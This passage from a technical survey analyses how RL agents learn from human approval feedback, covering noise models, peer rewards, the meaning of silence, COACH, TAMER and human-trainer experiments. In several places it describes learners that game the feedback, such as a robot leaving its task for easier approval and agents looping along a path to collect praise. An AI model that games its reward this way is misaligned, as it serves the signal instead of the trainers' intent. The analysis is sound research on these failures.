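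For comparison, a program labeled the same videos by checking whether each action matched one policy that always wins. This is match feedback in the strict sense, except that the program gave no label for situations that were not in its training.

| Source of labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
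| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |

People helped twice as much as the program on one board and more than three times as much on the other. Cederborg and colleagues examined the program's labels and found that it had rejected good moves belonging to other winning strategies. The volunteers may have approved several ways of winning. If so, their labels were better for the game because they were not strict match feedback.

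This is encouraging evidence about learning speed, but it doesn't show whether labels alone would teach a policy, because the learner would eventually have mastered both boards from the game's rewards. The reported margins of error are also too narrow for conclusions about people in general, because the calculation counts 780 training runs as separate samples even though they came from only 26 teachers.

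### Errors that vary between states

For example, a person might watch a cleaning robot through a camera. In a dim room, the right action is to keep cleaning, but the person can't see well and approves it only 60% of the time. They approve the wrong action, leaving for a bright hall, 10% of the time. In the hall, they can see well and approve the right action 95% of the time. The robot can stay in the hall forever.

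Staying in the room gives a total approval of 0.6/(1 − γ). Leaving gives 0.1 + 0.95γ/(1 − γ), which is more when γ is above 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 6 and 8.65, so a robot that maximises total approval leaves the room, even though the person approves the right action far more often than the wrong one. A robot that considers only the current step keeps cleaning, because cleaning is approved 60% of the time and leaving 10%.

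More generally, let g be the smallest gap in approval between right and wrong actions in any state, and let v be the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates of right actions across states. Moving to an easier state can gain at most γv/(1 − γ) later on, so the target stays optimal in a never-ending process if

g > γv / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.5, approval of right actions can vary by only about 5.6 percentage points between states. With γ = 0, it can vary by any amount.

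Methods that use an approval rate of one half as the threshold still fail when γ is 0. Suppose that in some cell the person approves the right move 45% of the time and each of the two wrong moves 10% of the time. Majority voting rejects all three. Under policy shaping, all three surpluses fall, on average by 0.1 per label for the right move and by 0.8 for each wrong one. The robot always picks the move with the highest surplus, so in the long run it chooses the right move only 80% of the time. Comparing the approval rates with each other solves the problem. With 44 answers per move, the right move has the highest approval rate with at least 99% probability.

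### Peer rewards

In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a convergence theorem for Q-learning with noisy rewards. After each step, the learner draws a second noisy reward from a randomly chosen state and action, and subtracts it from the one it just received. They call the difference the peer reward.

The theorem covers rewards with two levels. For match feedback, let e₊ be the probability of a "no" after a match and e₋ the probability of a "yes" after a mismatch. These may differ, but each must be the same in every state, and their sum must be below 1. The average peer reward is then

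(1 − e₋ − e₊) · I(s, a) + a constant.

In a process that never ends, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Q-learning therefore converges to the target with probability 1 if its step sizes shrink suitably and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. A second theorem, for a related algorithm, implies that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − e₋ − e₊)². This expression is about 2.8 when both error rates are 0.2, and 25 when both are 0.4.

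Neither ordinary Q-learning nor learning with peer rewards requires knowing the error rates. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of peer rewards over earlier corrections, but their analysis shows that the uncorrected noisy reward also has the form (1 − e₋ − e₊) · I(s, a) plus a constant, so the same proof covers it. Subtracting a random reward, as peer rewards do, adds variance and doesn't make the limit more correct in this setting.

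The theorem does not cover the cleaning robot, because the error rates in that example depend on the room. It also does not cover tasks that end, although the published algorithm allows for them. In the original corridor with η = 0.2, the average peer reward is 0.4 for a match and −0.2 for a mismatch. If entering the dock ends the run and γ = 0.9, the robot again has a reason to turn away from the dock, because moving left once from cell 4 and then right twice earns about 0.48, while moving right immediately earns 0.4.

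Peer rewards still helped in several experiments. In a simulated game of balancing a pole on a cart, a program flipped 20% of the rewards. The average score after training was 168.8 with the noisy rewards, 195.5 with peer rewards and 195.6 with the true ones. When the program flipped 30%, however, the average was 174.1 with peer rewards and 177.1 with the noisy ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subtraction may encourage exploration by breaking ties. Episodes in this game end when the pole falls, so the constant may also have affected learning.

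### What silence means

Many learners treat a missing answer as a reward of 0, but in some codings 0 also stands for an actual answer. The table shows the average reward for a right and a wrong action when three kinds of error-free trainer teach a robot that counts silence as 0.

| Trainer | Yes = 1, no = 0 | Yes = +1, no = −1 | Yes = 0, no = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
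| Only praises | 1 and 0 | +1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only criticises | 0 and 0 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |

Under the 1/0 coding, silence counts as a no, so the robot learns nothing from someone who only criticises. The 0/−1 coding counts silence as a yes, which makes praise alone uninformative. Only the +1/−1 coding, where silence is neutral, gives right and wrong actions different values whether the person only praises, only criticises or does both. It can still mislead a robot that looks ahead if the person praises in one room and only criticises in another. Right actions then earn 1 per step in the first room and 0 in the second, so the robot may prefer the first room even if the target policy would leave it.

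Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, model silence explicitly. In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they think is right, and with probability μ₋ after one they think is wrong. Silence therefore has probability

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a right action, and εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

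A trainer who mostly praises might have ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so one silence divides the odds that the action was right by about six. If the trainer mostly criticises and the two values of μ are swapped, silence multiplies those odds by the same factor. If μ₊ = μ₋, silence is not evidence either way.

SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) takes ε, μ₊ and μ₋ as given and finds the policy that makes the trainer's responses most probable. A second version, I-SABL, also infers the trainer's habits. Once explicit answers have made the right action clear in some states, I-SABL can use the trainer's silences in those states to infer what silence usually means.

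Most of the trainers that Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied left some actions unanswered, on purpose or out of habit. Their longer account of this work, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), classifies 227 training sessions. In 125, the trainer usually responded to correct actions but not to incorrect ones. The trainer usually responded to both in 93 sessions, mostly to incorrect actions in six, and usually to neither in three.

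In the first of two online studies, volunteers taught an animated dog to run towards rats approaching from twelve places. The dog learned the complete policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with a learner that ignored silence, and 19% with one that counted silence as 0. In the second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Many volunteers dropped out, and 55 of the 126 in the first study didn't finish training a single dog.

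Misinterpreting a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. With a simulated trainer who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the intended policy in a grid world after about 69 steps. SABL took about 65 steps when it had the correct model of the trainer and 153 when it assumed the trainer nearly always answered. When it assumed the trainer mostly criticised, it failed in most runs because it treated the silence after each wrong action as approval.

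Loftin and colleagues support these algorithms with experiments and offer no convergence theorem. Their model does allow a guarantee for a much simpler learner, though. With the +1/−1 coding and silence as 0, the average response to the right action exceeds the average response to any wrong one by

(1 − 2ε)(2 − μ₊ − μ₋).

This is positive whenever ε is below ½ and the trainer isn't always silent. A robot with γ = 0 will therefore find the target without knowing the trainer's habits, as long as it tries every action often enough in each state and picks the one with the highest average feedback. SABL's advantage in the experiments was that it needed fewer steps.

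The proof for policy shaping does not extend to this model, because Advise discards silences. Suppose the trainer errs 20% of the time and mostly praises, again with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. A wrong action then gets a "right" label 18% of the time, a "wrong" label 8% of the time and silence otherwise. Its surplus of "right" labels therefore grows as the robot repeats it, and after an unlucky start the robot can settle on it for good. With these values of μ, this can happen whenever the error rate is above 10%. Trainers who mostly praise were the largest group in Loftin and colleagues' data.

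Another approach gives the person more responses to choose from. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), an operator reviews recorded play and marks actions as good or bad, but can also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Training ignores these two responses, so the program doesn't have to guess why a label is missing. However, FRESH gives the agent a bonus for following the predicted best action only where its neural networks agree closely. An agent that looks ahead could therefore learn to favour situations where the operator had given many labels.

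In all these models, a trainer's habits stay fixed during training, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that feedback on the same action changes with how the learner behaved earlier.

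## Do people give match feedback?

When people can praise and scold a learner as they like, many do not give match feedback. They may praise an action they don't ultimately want because it improves on what the learner did before. A robot that takes every "yes" to mean the action matches the target policy can then settle on a policy that is only partly right.

### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells. Participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

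After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from an electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50. Each participant trained the dog for three episodes from the same starting cell, but the dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it was always alright, so everyone rated the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

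The mean rating of that step was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The medians were 24, −23.5 and −18. Ratings in the group with the bad dog differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Match feedback depends only on the state and the action, so it would have been the same in all three groups.

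The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that the step earned praise on average after bad behaviour. Ratings after bad behaviour varied widely, and their average was only just significantly above zero. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it doesn't explain why the same step gets praise in one group and blame in another.

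The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the direct question "Is this the action you want?" A slider with treats and shocks encourages people to decide what will help the dog learn. Someone might reward the dog for finally avoiding the green cells, but still answer "no" if asked whether they wanted the detour. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that instructions can change what trainers' responses mean, so the wording could matter a great deal. The experiment also compared different people and analysed a single step, so it doesn't show how often one trainer's answers would change during a long session.

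### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model human feedback as the advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measured on the task the person cares about. Suppose a robot in a hall can take three routes to its dock, worth 10, 7 and 2 in total discounted reward. The table shows the feedback on the route worth 7 under each model, next to the ratings from the dog experiment.

| Learner's usual behaviour | Advantage of the middling route | Match feedback | Mean rating of the dog's step |
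|---|---|---|---|
| Worst route, or bad dog | 7 − 2 = +5 | No | 9.8 |
| Middling route, or alright dog | 7 − 7 = 0 | No | −18.3 |
| Best route, or good dog | 7 − 10 = −3 | No | −10.8 |

Only the signs of the predictions and ratings can be compared. The advantage model predicts the sign correctly in the first and third rows, but in the second it predicts that people will be indifferent, whereas they gave their harshest average rating. Match feedback fits the second and third rows but not the first. This may be because people compare the dog's behaviour with both its past behaviour and the behaviour they want.

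The advantage model reproduces three training strategies that MacGlashan and colleagues consider useful. In one, the trainer responds more strongly to larger improvements. For a robot that usually takes the worst route, switching to the best route earns +8 and switching to the middling one earns +5. In another, praise fades as the learner improves, so the trainer doesn't have to announce that training is over. If the robot takes the best route with probability p and the worst one otherwise, the advantage of the best route is 8(1 − p), which falls from 4 at p = ½ to 0.8 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 1.

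The third strategy is to praise a mere improvement at first and criticise it later, as in the first and third rows of the table. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name. This strategy gives the learner a direction to follow even when it is unlikely to find the best action by itself.

### Why COACH converges under this model

The basic COACH update multiplies the latest action's score g by the feedback f. MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the average feedback is Q^π(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any benchmark that is the same for all actions in a state. By the policy gradient theorem, an update that uses Q^π alone follows the gradient of the expected reward. Subtracting the benchmark makes no difference on average, because

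Σ_a π(s, a) · g(s, a) · v(s) = v(s) · Σ_a ∇π(s, a) = 0.

The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Setting v(s) = V^π(s) gives the advantage. COACH then converges to a local optimum of the hidden task, under the usual conditions on the step sizes and the weight each state gets.

To give an exact advantage, the trainer would need to know the learner's action probabilities, but in practice the trainer has to estimate them by watching the learner. The argument still holds with some error, since a trainer who is too generous in one state does no harm on average if they are equally generous to every action in that state.

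E-COACH also keeps a trace, so each response changes the preferences for earlier actions as well. In their Theorem 4, Shah and colleagues show that this does no harm on average under advantage feedback. With the parameters fixed during an episode, the total change is

α Σ_t γ^t g_t (A_t + γA_{t+1} + γ²A_{t+2} + …),

where A_t is the advantage of the action at step t. In any later state s, the robot draws its action from π, so the average advantage there is

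Σ_a π(s, a) · (Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)) = V^π(s) − V^π(s) = 0.

For example, a robot that takes the best and worst routes equally often has a value of 6. Its advantages are +4 and −4, which average to zero. This is true whatever the robot did earlier, so the later terms average to zero and only A_t remains. Replacing A_t with the action-value Q^π(s_t, a_t) doesn't change the average update either, by the benchmark argument above. The result is the same gradient as in Theorem 1, but for the hidden task. Theorem 4 therefore has the same limits as Theorem 1, including the possibility of ending at a poor local optimum.

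The same calculation applies to COACH's own trace for any decay factor λ, because λ only multiplies terms that average to zero. Match answers don't cancel this way. In the earlier junction example, the later "yes" answers from the cupboard drew E-COACH away from the target.

With a trace, however, the trainer's benchmark has to be right. Suppose it is too low by 1 for the kitchen, so every action there gets feedback 1 higher than its advantage. The trace credits this extra praise to the moves that brought the robot to the kitchen, and the robot learns to go there too often. Without a trace, the same mistake would do no harm on average.

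### When people give only the sign

Both convergence arguments use the size of the advantage, but a person with two buttons can give only its sign, +1 for "better than usual" and −1 for "worse". Suppose the robot takes the best route 90% of the time and the worst route 10% of the time. The value of this policy is 9.2, so the advantages are +0.8 and −7.2, and their average is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 7.2 = 0. The signs average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The cancellation in Theorem 4 therefore fails, and a learner with a trace tends to move toward places where it already behaves well, as it does under match feedback.

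Without a trace, the sign can still be enough to improve the policy. Take a softmax policy with a separate score for every action in every state, and let f̄ be the average feedback in some state. The exact average update changes the score of action a in proportion to π(a)(f(a) − f̄). By the performance-difference identity, a small update of this kind changes the policy's value by an amount that depends, in each state, on

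Σ_a π(a)² · A(a) · (f(a) − f̄).

Since f̄ lies between −1 and 1, f(a) − f̄ and the advantage never have opposite signs. No term in the sum can therefore be negative, so small enough updates never make the policy worse to first order. This argument gives no rate and assumes exact averages.

When states share parameters, updates that use only the signs of the advantages can move a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose one parameter controls how often the robot takes a certain action in three rooms that it visits equally often. Compared with the alternative, the action loses 0.1 in two of the rooms and gains 8 in the third. Updates that use the true advantages raise the parameter, but updates that use only their signs lower it, because two of the three signs are negative.

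### What goes wrong for learners that expect match feedback

The elimination learner repeats the first action that gets a "yes". If the robot in the hall tries the worst route first, it gets a "no". If it tries the middling route next, a person who rewards improvement says "yes". The robot then keeps taking the middling route and never tries the best one. The limit of S(K − 1) mistakes no longer applies, because it assumes that only the target's action gets a "yes".

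Letting a later "no" overrule an earlier "yes" helps only if the person eventually objects. Under the exact advantage model, the person never objects, because the middling route has an advantage of 0 once the robot always takes it. The average rating of −18.3 in the dog experiment suggests that real trainers might.

A robot that counts votes has a related problem. If the middling route collects 20 "right" labels while the robot still performs poorly, the person must give more than 20 "wrong" labels to make the count negative. The guarantees for policy shaping in the previous section assumed independent errors at a constant rate, but when people praise improvement, their misleading labels concentrate on the same actions early in training.

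The person may also reject the target's own action. Suppose the best route uses a staircase, but the robot hasn't yet learned to climb stairs. If it takes the stairs now, it will fall, so the action's advantage is negative. If the person says "no", the elimination learner rules out the staircase for good, even if the robot later learns to climb.

Shah and colleagues say it is not known precisely how TAMER responds to advantage feedback. They argue that choosing the action with the highest prediction should work if the predictions keep up with the changing advantages. But TAMER doesn't update its prediction for an action it has stopped taking. The middling route might keep a prediction of +5 from when the robot performed badly, while the feedback for the best route fades to 0. The robot would then go back to the middling route. If the predictions are stored in a table, the robot eventually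 stops going back, because each time it does, it receives criticism that lowers the outdated prediction.

Q-learning is difficult here because its reward changes whenever its policy does. Shah and colleagues conjecture that carefully shrinking the step size could let the policy and the reward converge together, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1, without seeing the image features that the robot used.

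Nobody could give strict match feedback at this speed. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and the robot takes 6 to 24 actions in that time. People therefore judge a short stretch of behaviour with each button press.

The trainer taught five behaviours:

- following a pink ball;
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
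- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far;
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- going to the cylinder.

COACH learned each of the five behaviors in less than two minutes, including checking the result. TAMER learned the first three but failed on the last two, which the trainer built up from simpler lessons. To teach the robot to go back and forth, the trainer first taught it how to behave with the ball alone and then with the cylinder alone. With TAMER, the second lesson partly erased the first, and the robot drifted off course on its way to the ball.

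The trainer used the ball as a lure to teach the robot to go to the cylinder. The robot learned to follow the ball, followed it to the cylinder, and received a +4 for the whole sequence. COACH could credit this reward to a long series of earlier actions, which TAMER cannot do.

The researchers also designed a case in which TAMER consistently unlearned a correct behaviour. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded this with a single press, the robot moved forward.

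TAMER treats feedback as the value it should predict, and it had added the rapid presses together into one large value. The single press had a much smaller value, so it lowered the prediction for staying until it fell below the prediction for moving forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback strengthens the action it follows. Strict match feedback would also have prevented the failure, because every "yes" would have had the same value.

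The study shows that one person can train a fast-moving robot this way, with unequal and occasional feedback. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the results are qualitative and the only trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately used the strategies it was designed to handle.

### Praise as a message

In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people use praise as an incentive or as a message about which actions are right. Participants taught a virtual dog on a nine-tile grid to follow a four-step path to a house without entering the garden. Their responses ranged from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with praise at 0.5.

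In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, so they had never seen any of the dogs move before. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by response pattern. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which is a graded form of match feedback. Another group of 16 rewarded moves onto any path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into smaller groups.

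Misunderstanding the task probably explains only part of the second pattern, because 11 of those 16 people had mentioned going to the house when they described the goal beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. If a robot took their "yes" answers literally, it could go up and down the path forever.

The second experiment used a single dog that followed a script and gradually improved. Over time, people gave weaker praise for the correct moves before the final one, but they didn't stop praising them. The praise was still about 0.65 on the last day of a version with two perfect days, and about 0.43 in a version with seven in a row. Match feedback would have stayed constant, while the advantage would have fallen to 0 for a dog that always made the right move. A learner that records only "yes" or "no" would not be affected by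 fading of this size, because the sign stays positive.

These results concern correct moves, whereas the reversal that MacGlashan and colleagues found concerned a detour. Both findings could hold if people approve correct moves throughout training but also approve some wrong ones early on. An early "yes" would then be less reliable than a late one.

The second experiment also supports the advantage model's assumption that trainers can judge the learner's current policy by watching. In the shorter version, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its scripted ability at 0.95 on average. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44.

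Other research also suggests that people regard punishment as a message. In the experiments in *Punishment*, people expected that a punishment that conveyed a message but imposed no loss on the recipient would work as well as one that imposed a loss. In some situations they preferred the one without a loss.

In Ho and colleagues' third experiment, 540 people, in three studies of 180, trained programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs treated praise and punishment as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind. Others, including a form of Q-learning, were designed to maximise the total feedback. People taught both kinds to stay on the path but were much more successful at getting the first kind to enter the house. The second kind often walked back and forth along the path, collecting praise.

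The trainers did not respond by praising these programs less for the intermediate steps. Programs that planned ahead with a model of the grid, and so were better at maximising reward, tended to be harder to train than those that used Q-learning. The main result was the same when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

Each episode ended when the learner reached the house, so the trainers had created the kind of loop that makes match rewards misleading in tasks that end. In the first experiment, 36 of the 39 participants also rewarded at least one such loop. E-COACH also maximises total feedback, so it would have the same incentive to stay outside the house if people trained it this way.
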